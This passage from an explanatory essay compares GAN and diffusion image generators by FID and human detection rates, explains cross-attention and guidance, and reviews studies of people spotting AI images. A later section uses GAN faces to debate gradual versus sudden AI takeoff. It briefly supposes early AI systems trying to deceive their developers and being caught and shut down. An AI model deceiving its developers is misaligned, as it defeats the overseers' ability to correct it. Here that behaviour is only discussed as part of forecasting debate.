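| | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.26 | 16.0% |
| | StyleNAT | GAN | 2.11 | 29.9% |
| | Latent diffusion | diffusion | 8.11 | 18.6% |
| Bedrooms | StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 21.7% |
| | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
| | DDPM | diffusion | 5.18 | 26.7% |
| | ADM | diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| ImageNet | BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
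| | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| | GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| | ADM, no guidance | diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| | Latent diffusion | diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |

On faces, the gap between StyleGAN2-ADA and latent diffusion is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison may also be unfair to diffusion. Latent diffusion was the only diffusion model in the face test, and Stein and colleagues' copy of it had an FID of 8.11, worse than the 4.98 its developers had reported. They asked the developers about the discrepancy and got no reply.

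These results also make it hard to say that face quality had reached its ceiling by 2020. People misjudged only 21.5% of the pictures in the StyleGAN2-ADA test, even though the images were just 256 pixels wide. The error rates of roughly 50% for StyleGAN2 came from screened portraits and mostly from people with no practice. The error rate for StyleNAT, a GAN from November 2022, was 29.9%, so there was still room for better faces, and some of the improvement came from a GAN.

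On bedrooms, ADM's error rate was 17 points higher than StyleGAN's, far more than chance could explain. Part of the gap may be due to StyleGAN's age, since it dates from 2018 and the test had no StyleGAN2 bedrooms. But the much newer Diffusion-Projected GAN did even worse than StyleGAN.

On ImageNet, some of the diffusion models used guidance, which gives up variety for realism much as truncation does in GANs. The fair comparison is therefore between ADM without guidance and BigGAN without truncation, and ADM still does clearly better, with 26.6% to BigGAN's 15.8%.

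Human and automated rankings often differ. InsGen and Projected GAN had the same FID on faces, but people made more than twice as many errors when telling InsGen's faces from real ones. The bedroom generator with the best FID had one of the lowest human error rates. On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL had a better FID than latent diffusion but half the human error rate.

Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet category and found that the disagreement couldn't be explained by FID penalising the diffusion models for making realistic but unvaried images. GigaGAN matched the variety of the real photographs less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet had a better FID than many of them.

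The team mainly blamed Inception-v3, the classifier behind the FID, and recommended replacing it with DINOv2, a newer network trained on 142 million unlabeled images. This works well for bedrooms, where the new distance is 60 for ADM, 240 for StyleGAN and 548 for Diffusion-Projected GAN. It works less well for faces, where StyleGAN2-ADA came eighth of nine generators by the new distance but third by human error rate, so no automated score yet seems reliable for comparing portraits.

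### How a prompt steers a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix a training image with random noise and have a network predict the noise. They repeat this with many images and amounts of noise. To make a picture, the network starts from pure noise, predicts what to remove, removes a little of it, and repeats.

Rombach and colleagues made this cheaper by working on a compressed image. In their text-to-image model, a separate network first shrinks a 256×256 picture to a 32×32 grid of features, and another network turns the finished grid back into a picture. For the version that takes text, the training loss is

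L = E[‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²]

where ε is the noise that was added, z_t is the noisy grid at step t, y is the caption and τ is a network that turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. The denoising network ε_θ can predict the noise better if it uses the caption. If the caption mentions a dog, a vague brown patch is more likely to be fur than wood.

The words reach the image through cross-attention:

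Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each position in the image supplies a query (a row of Q), and each word supplies a key (a row of K) and some content (a row of V). The formula scores how well each query matches each key, scaled by the length d of the vectors, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one position scores 2 for "man" and 0 for "pizza", the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so that part of the picture takes most of its information from "man". Another position can have the opposite weights. Because this happens at every denoising step, the words can influence both the layout and the later details.

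Guidance then strengthens the effect of the prompt. The network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_without + s(ε_with − ε_without)

If the model predicts 0.2 for a value without the prompt and 0.4 with it, a guidance scale s of 1.5 gives 0.5. Guidance lowered the FID of the model by Rombach and colleagues from 23.31 to 12.63 on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. They used s = 1.5 for that score but made the sample pictures in the paper with much stronger guidance, s = 10.

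The FID gain suggests that control and quality are hard to separate, since a technique for making images follow the prompt also improved their measured quality. The evidence from human judges is weaker. In the test by Stein and colleagues, the human error rate for ADM's ImageNet images was about the same with guidance (24.8%) as without it (26.6%). But for DiT, a later diffusion model, stronger guidance raised the error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%.

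### A man eating pizza in a park

A request for a photo of a young man eating a slice of pizza on the grass in a sunny park includes a person, an object, a place and the relations between them. The man has to be on the grass, holding the slice to his mouth, with light and shadows that fit the scene.

StyleGAN2 takes only random numbers as input, so it can't be given such a request. By 2021, researchers could partly get around this by using CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, to search for the latent code whose picture best fitted a description. With a generator trained on FFHQ, the search might find a man of about the right age, in sunlight, with a green blur behind him. It would be very unlikely to find him sitting on a lawn with a slice of pizza, because the training photographs are close crops of faces and the generator has learned almost nothing about what lies outside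 that frame.

Training one GAN on pizzas and another on parks wouldn't solve the problem, because separate generators can't coordinate details such as how the fingers curve around the crust or how the slice hides part of the mouth. Someone pasting their pictures together would still have to work out those details.

A text-conditioned diffusion model trained on a broad collection of images can attempt the whole scene. Rombach and colleagues trained their text-to-image model on about 400 million captioned images, while FFHQ contains 70,000 portraits. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion almost exactly this pizza prompt and got the scene in several photographic styles. They also show a generated image of a man eating pizza in which the fingers on his left hand don't look anatomically possible.

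### Two readings of the 2022 leap

One reading is that image quality was already high by 2020 and the new systems extended it to other subjects. The evidence from faces supports this. In the test by Stein and colleagues, the diffusion model fooled people no more often than StyleGAN2-ADA did, which suggests that diffusion did little to make faces more realistic, even if there was still room to improve. A face GAN also couldn't have drawn the man in the park, however realistic its portraits were.

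The other reading is that generated pictures of arbitrary scenes had never looked photographic before 2021, so realism and breadth improved together. COCO scores support this. Rombach and colleagues list an FID of 26.94 for LAFITE, a text-to-image GAN from 2021, and 27.10 for CogView, a system from the same year that was neither a GAN nor a diffusion model. Their own guided model scored 12.63, and two other models from late 2021 and early 2022 scored 12.24 and 11.84. Size may account for some of the gap, since LAFITE had only 75 million weights and the guided model had 1.45 billion, but CogView had 4 billion and did no better than LAFITE.

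"Never looked photographic" is a little too strong, since a minority of BigGAN's images of dogs and lemons fooled people in 2019. But it seems fair for scenes with several people or objects.

The two readings differ mostly in what they count as quality. Between 2020 and 2022, the best pictures of the easiest subject improved little, but the average picture of a randomly chosen subject improved a lot.

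Bedrooms are the most useful case for telling whether the new methods improved image quality or only added breadth, because they are a narrow domain and the generators took no text. The bedroom images did improve, with error rates rising from 21.7% for StyleGAN (2018) to 26.7% for DDPM (2020), 29.7% for an improved DDPM (early 2021) and 38.7% for ADM (May 2021). Diffusion models therefore improved raw image quality, but much of the improvement came before the public noticed. On ImageNet, too, latent diffusion from December 2021 (30.9%) did about as well as DiT from December 2022 at its usual guidance setting (28.6%).

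The main gap in this evidence is that it leaves out the text-to-image systems that became famous in 2022, such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Stein and colleagues only included generators trained on the dataset in question, and those systems learned from far larger collections. Later studies tested systems of that kind, though mostly newer versions.

### How well people spot newer images

*Seeing is not always believing* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, found that people mistook 44.2% of AI-generated images for real photographs. They also mistook about a third of the real photographs for AI images, so part of the confusion came from a general suspicion of images.

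In the largest study, Kamali and colleagues collected 539,749 judgements from 37,568 visitors to a public website in the first half of 2024. The images were 149 photographs and 450 pictures of people generated by Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs.

| Scene | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on photographs |
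|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

The team concluded that more complex scenes are easier to spot, but the averages support this only weakly, since candid groups were barely easier to spot than portraits. The difference is clearer in the tenth of generated images that were hardest to spot, which included about 16% of the portraits and 3% of the posed groups.

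The way the researchers selected images probably hides some of the difference. They chose their 450 images from more than 3,000. They had particular trouble getting Stable Diffusion to produce groups of people without obvious faults, so three quarters of the images from that system were portraits. They also left out of the analysis any image that more than 90% of people got right.

To measure the effect of selection, the team reran 39 of the prompts and kept all 482 new images. The originals were harder to spot as generated than 84% of the new ones. Where only 30–50% of people had recognised the original as generated, recognition of the new versions was 31 percentage points higher on average. Part of that gap arises because the team picked those originals for the comparison after people had found them hard to recognise. The gap is still good evidence that a typical output in 2024 was much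 less realistic than a chosen one.

People also recognized generated images more accurately when they had longer to look, with accuracy rising from 72% after one second to 82% after 20 seconds. The extra time helped most with faults in how objects work, such as slack guitar strings. People did worse than guessing on 43% of the generated images when they had one second, and on 17% when they had unlimited time.

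Training can help too. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US intelligence analysts judged a subset of the same images. After a 30-minute lesson, their accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because they mistook fewer real photographs for generated ones.

More careful selection with a newer generator gave very different results. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran captions of real photographs of men and women through Midjourney v7 several times each and kept the most realistic results. The prompts included a man walking through an airport and a woman smiling in front of a restaurant. The 165 participants were right 54% of the time overall and recognised only 52% of the generated images. By 2025, the best of several attempts at an ordinary scene with one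 person could therefore fool people about as well as a screened StyleGAN2 portrait had in 2020. The study used only 120 pictures, so the exact percentage matters less than the finding that such scenes could bring accuracy close to chance.

### Old GAN faces against newer generators

Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz mixed GAN faces with images from newer systems. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people who played in August 2024. The pictures included about 350 real images and 700 from diffusion models such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. Players were right 62% of the time.

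People were right less than half the time on only two types of generated image: GAN faces, and real photographs in which a diffusion model had replaced a single object or area. Windows Central's *Only slightly better than a coin flip* puts the failure rate for GAN images at 55%, the highest of any generator. GAN faces thus fooled people more often than complete pictures from systems several years newer.

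This result doesn't show that GANs were better. Roca and colleagues warn against using the quiz to rank generators, because they didn't balance the difficulty or subjects of the images. The GAN pictures were all faces, while the others included landscapes and objects. But players found pictures of people easier than other subjects on average, so the subject doesn't obviously explain why the GAN faces did so well.

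The researchers attribute this to style. GAN faces look like amateur snapshots because the GANs were trained on snapshots, while companies tune products such as Midjourney to produce a polished, studio-like look that people have learned to recognise. If this is right, the newer systems could perhaps have made more convincing snapshots, but didn't by default.

A later test of portraits fits this explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people photographs from FFHQ and portraits that GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had produced in July 2025. Average accuracy was 85%, much higher than in the tests of StyleGAN2. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that people recognised 80.4% of the GPT-4o portraits and 88.9% of the Imagen 3 portraits as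 AI-generated. Among people who took the test on phones, those who said they had checked the texture or looked for a painting-like appearance did somewhat better.

These results don't show that generators became less capable. People had seen far more AI images by 2025 than by 2020, and StyleGAN2 had an advantage in any comparison with FFHQ because it had trained on those photographs, whereas a general-purpose system has to produce the look of a Flickr snapshot from instructions. Still, the results make it difficult to argue that text-to-image systems succeeded because their faces were more convincing.

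### GANs after 2020

GANs kept improving on the measures researchers used for them. StyleGAN-XL lowered the FID on full-size FFHQ portraits to 2.02, from StyleGAN2's 2.84. Two years later, the diffusion model in *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) still did not match that score. But people found StyleGAN-XL's smaller face images easier to spot as fake than StyleGAN2-ADA's, which is a reason to discount its record FID.

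GigaGAN, from 2023, was much larger than earlier GANs that generated images from text prompts. In the ImageNet test by Stein and colleagues, it had the highest human error rate of the three GANs, at 21.2%, but every diffusion model had a higher one. Even at this scale, GANs hadn't caught up with diffusion models on varied subjects.

In 2025, R3GAN, a simplified design by Huang and colleagues, beat StyleGAN2 on small FFHQ faces with an FID of 2.75. StyleGAN-XL's developers had already reported a lower, and therefore better, FID of 2.19 at the same size.

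The clearest remaining advantage of GANs is speed. A GAN makes a picture in one pass through its network, while Dhariwal and Nichol used 1,000 denoising steps for their LSUN images and 250 for most of their ImageNet images. GANs also remain common in systems that swap faces in video, according to Roca and colleagues.

Latent diffusion also kept some adversarial training. Rombach and colleagues trained the network that compresses and restores images partly against a discriminator, which judges small patches of the restored image. They did this to avoid the blur that comes from minimising pixel error.

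## Is this record evidence that AI progress is gradual?

The face record is weak evidence that AI progress in general is gradual. It shows that a field can move fast without any project getting very far ahead. But it covers one narrow task, and it looks smooth mostly on measures that researchers invented after much of the progress had happened.

### Fast but continuous

In late 2019, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, used GAN faces to explain what he meant by continuous takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI reaches and then passes human ability. Barnett called it continuous if powerful AI develops roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress, and no single project suddenly builds something much more competent than everything before it. Many people called this view "slow takeoff", a name Barnett thought was misleading because progress can be continuous and still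 very fast.

In his account of GAN faces, each paper from 2014 to late 2018 improved slightly on the last and used more computing power.

Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden matters for safety. If each AI is only slightly better than the last, developers can probably catch the first systems that try to deceive them, shut them down and learn from the failure. If one system could suddenly become far more capable, its developers would have to get its goals right the first time. Gradual progress can still lead to large differences in power. Barnett pointed out that rifles improved gradually but gave the countries that could make them a huge advantage over those that couldn't.

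Progressive GAN put the resolution of generated faces roughly two to five years ahead of the earlier trend, which is too large a jump to call "minor improvements". Nvidia also led for over two years, making all three of the leading face generators between October 2017 and December 2019. But it published its methods and other laboratories could afford to use them, so its lead was far from the kind that people worry about in a sudden takeoff.

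### Did the real break come in 2014?

One reader doubted that GANs are evidence for a *quick* takeoff, because faces had only become a target in 2014. The number of GAN papers then grew from a few to thousands a year, budgets rose, and researchers found easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. The reader thought people could have made far better faces in 2014 if they had already cared about the task for some time. General intelligence was already a target, so it might not see a similar burst.

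Barnett replied that he had used GANs to illustrate the term, not as evidence for anything. He wasn't arguing that they were a good model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He still thought they fitted his definition because the papers' results improved gradually and predictably. But he allowed that there might have been a discontinuity in 2014, when faces first became a target.

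He may have conceded too much. The first GAN faces scored about the same as those of an older method, so there is little sign that quality jumped in 2014. It seems more likely that the rate of improvement changed afterwards. That is still a problem for extrapolation, because a trend line through pre-2014 face generators would probably have been much too flat.

Effort alone probably wouldn't have produced much better faces in 2014, either. The DCGAN design came only after failed attempts to scale up convolutional GANs, and the megapixel portraits needed a new image collection. More effort would have made these steps happen sooner, but it's hard to see how it could have made them all happen at once.

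### AlphaGo and the size of the field

Another reader suggested AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, as a counterexample. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. On the Elo rating scale, a player who is 400 points ahead should win ten games for every one they lose. If the other programs had all been equally strong, AlphaGo's win rate would put it about 1,080 points ahead of them (400 × log₁₀(0.998/0.002)).

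Barnett's impression was that AlphaGo had been a discontinuity. His best guess was that playing strength jumped because DeepMind had invested much more in Go than anyone else. He expected such funding gaps to be much smaller for economically useful systems, so he didn't think AlphaGo was good evidence that AGI would arrive suddenly.

Some evidence supports his guess. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that AlphaGo used far more hardware and data than earlier Go programs such as Crazy Stone and Pachi. Its largest version ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary ones. But AlphaGo's Elo rating rose only about linearly, or more slowly, as its hardware grew exponentially, so much faster improvement would also have required better algorithms.

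Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued that AlphaGo was less sudden than it looked, given the extra hardware, data and effort behind it. He pointed to Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was off by only one year. But progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thought an updated forecast would probably have given a later date.

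Faces are still a useful contrast with Go, because many groups were improving on each other's GANs, while in Go one company put a large, well-funded team on a problem that much smaller teams had been working on. A third reader wondered which of the two AGI would resemble. At the time, very few groups were explicitly aiming at AGI, and DeepMind had by far the most money, so if AGI were much closer than most people thought, the field might look more like Go. The reader found this implausible overall, because it would require a rise in capability so steep that nobody could detect it before someone had reached the top.

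A large number of researchers doesn't guarantee smooth progress either. Many people were working on GANs by October 2017, and Progressive GAN still made the largest jump in the record.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden AI takeoff, raises a more general objection in a written debate with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who thinks gradual progress is more likely (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky argues that people can always look back at a technology's history and find something that changed continuously. For example, AlphaGo contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, so a list of its technical ingredients would make it look like a small step. But it broke the trend in how well programs played Go, which is what Go players cared about.

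Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. The growth rate is the same both times, but people can only draw the smooth curve afterwards, when they know what to measure.

Barnett took the opposite side in a similar argument about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He showed that it mostly continued an existing trend in how well models predict text, and estimated that it was only a year or two ahead of that trend. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted from the trend what GPT-3 would be able to do. A small improvement in text prediction might make a useless model useful, and the trend doesn't show where that happens.

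Christiano answered that he would happily make gradualist predictions about things people care about, such as revenue, jobs or performance on any current benchmark. He said Yudkowsky should propose better measures if those were the wrong ones. This seems fair, since otherwise no smooth trend could count against Yudkowsky's view.

Christiano also responded on Go, guessing that AlphaGo would look much less like a break if playing strength were plotted against research spending as well as time. He could well be right, but he admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. Adding spending to the graph after a surprise is also the kind of choice Yudkowsky objects to. His argument would be more convincing if people had used spending to forecast a jump beforehand.

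Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their forecasts differed. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, favouring it over Christiano's by a factor of about two.

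The same objection about measures applies to the face record. FID, the FFHQ photographs and the HYPE test all date from 2017 or later, so nobody in 2014 could have extrapolated from them. Image size was available as a measure from the start, but it didn't rise smoothly.

### From faces to text prompts

OpenAI presented the first version of DALL-E in January 2021. If the face trend had been a good guide to AI images generally, someone could have used it before then to forecast generators like DALL-E, which draw any subject from a written prompt.

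In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored a dozen predictions from the start of 2017. They included forecasts about Atari games, Go, StarCraft, speech recognition and transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to help with another), but none about generating images. The omission is notable because Brundage followed AI progress closely, and it gives some idea of what people were watching at the time. It doesn't show that nobody forecast text-to-image systems.

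Brundage's overall Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, was 0.22. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The forecasts did better where there was a number to extrapolate. By extending a line on a graph, Brundage predicted that the best median score on Atari games would be 300–500% of a human tester's, and it was 434%.

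But the system that scored 434% used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best result Brundage knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%. The trend held largely because researchers spent more, which supports Christiano's interest in spending and gives less reason to expect the trend to continue on its own.

It's hard to see how anyone could have used the face trend to predict when the 2022 leap would come. A falling FID on portraits doesn't show when a generator will be able to depict a man eating pizza in a park. If the leap was mainly in the range of subjects generators could depict, the face trend measured the wrong quantity. There were better clues in other work, since researchers had generated birds from captions in 2016, and the BigGAN paper showed in 2018 that a larger network still helped on a very broad collection of images. Someone might have guessed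 the direction from these results, though probably not the year.

### Barnett's forecast about video

Barnett extrapolated from faces to video. He expected GAN video to progress similarly, from simple low-resolution clips to high definition (HD), and wrote that it would be unusual for someone to make HD videos with GANs in late 2019.

Someone already had. In August 2018, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Video-to-Video Synthesis*, used a GAN to make street scenes at 2048×1024 pixels and up to 30 seconds long. The user supplies a video in which every pixel has a label, such as road, car or building, and the generator turns it into realistic footage one frame at a time:

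new frame = (1 − m) × previous frame, shifted + m × newly drawn frame

The generator estimates how things have moved since the previous frame and shifts the old pixels to match. It then draws new pixels for whatever has just come into view. A mask m, between 0 and 1 at each pixel, sets how much weight the new pixel gets when the two are mixed. If m is 0.25, a shifted pixel with a brightness of 200 and a new one with a brightness of 100 combine to give 175. One discriminator scores single frames and another scores several in a row, so flicker counts against the generator. Training took about ten days on eight V100 processors, close to what StyleGAN2 needed a year later.

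Taken literally, Barnett's forecast was already wrong when he made it, but he was probably thinking of video made from random numbers, as GAN faces were. Wang and colleagues' generator had a much easier task because the user specified where every car was and how it moved. The researchers noted that generators without such input often produced short, low-resolution clips.

On that narrower reading, the forecast did quite well. *A Good Image Generator Is What You Need for High-Resolution Video Synthesis* (Tian, Ren and colleagues, 2021) lists inception scores, where higher is better, for several GANs on UCF-101, a collection of clips of human actions. The scores rose from 8.31 for a 2016 system to 11.85 for one from 2017, then 12.42 and 14.56 for two from 2018. The frame size of GAN-generated video also grew steadily, from 256×256 in 2019 to 512×512 in 2020 and 1024×1024 in April 2021, when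 Tian and colleagues published their system. Progressive GAN's still portraits had reached that size three and a half years earlier.

Video length improved less. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (2020) reports that videos generated from random numbers usually lasted a few seconds at most and showed simple content, such as a moving face.

The last doubling in size came from reusing an image generator. Tian and colleagues took a finished StyleGAN2, left its weights alone, and trained a second network to move through its latent codes. Each frame's code is the previous one plus a small step:

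z_t = z_(t−1) + λ × h_t × V

V is a set of directions in which the codes vary most, h_t is the motion network's output for how far to move along each one, and λ scales the step. With λ at 0.2, an output of 0.5 for one direction moves the code by 0.1 along it. StyleGAN2 turns each code into a frame, so the frames were sharp from the start and the new network only had to learn motion. Training took about a tenth as long as in earlier work. The method could also animate pets using movements learned from videos of people talking.

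Video generators could therefore benefit from years of progress in still images almost at once, and someone could have foreseen this only from the trend in images. The quality of individual frames carried over, but convincing motion over a long clip did not. In March 2023, *MotionVideoGAN* still described generating large, long, high-quality videos without user input as a challenging problem.

By then the most impressive video came from diffusion models. Google's Imagen Video made 1280×768 clips about five seconds long from written prompts in October 2022, and OpenAI's Sora, announced in February 2024, made HD clips of up to a minute. Barnett was right that video would go from crude clips to HD within a few years. But extrapolating from GAN faces would not have predicted that a different method would make video generation work for almost any subject.
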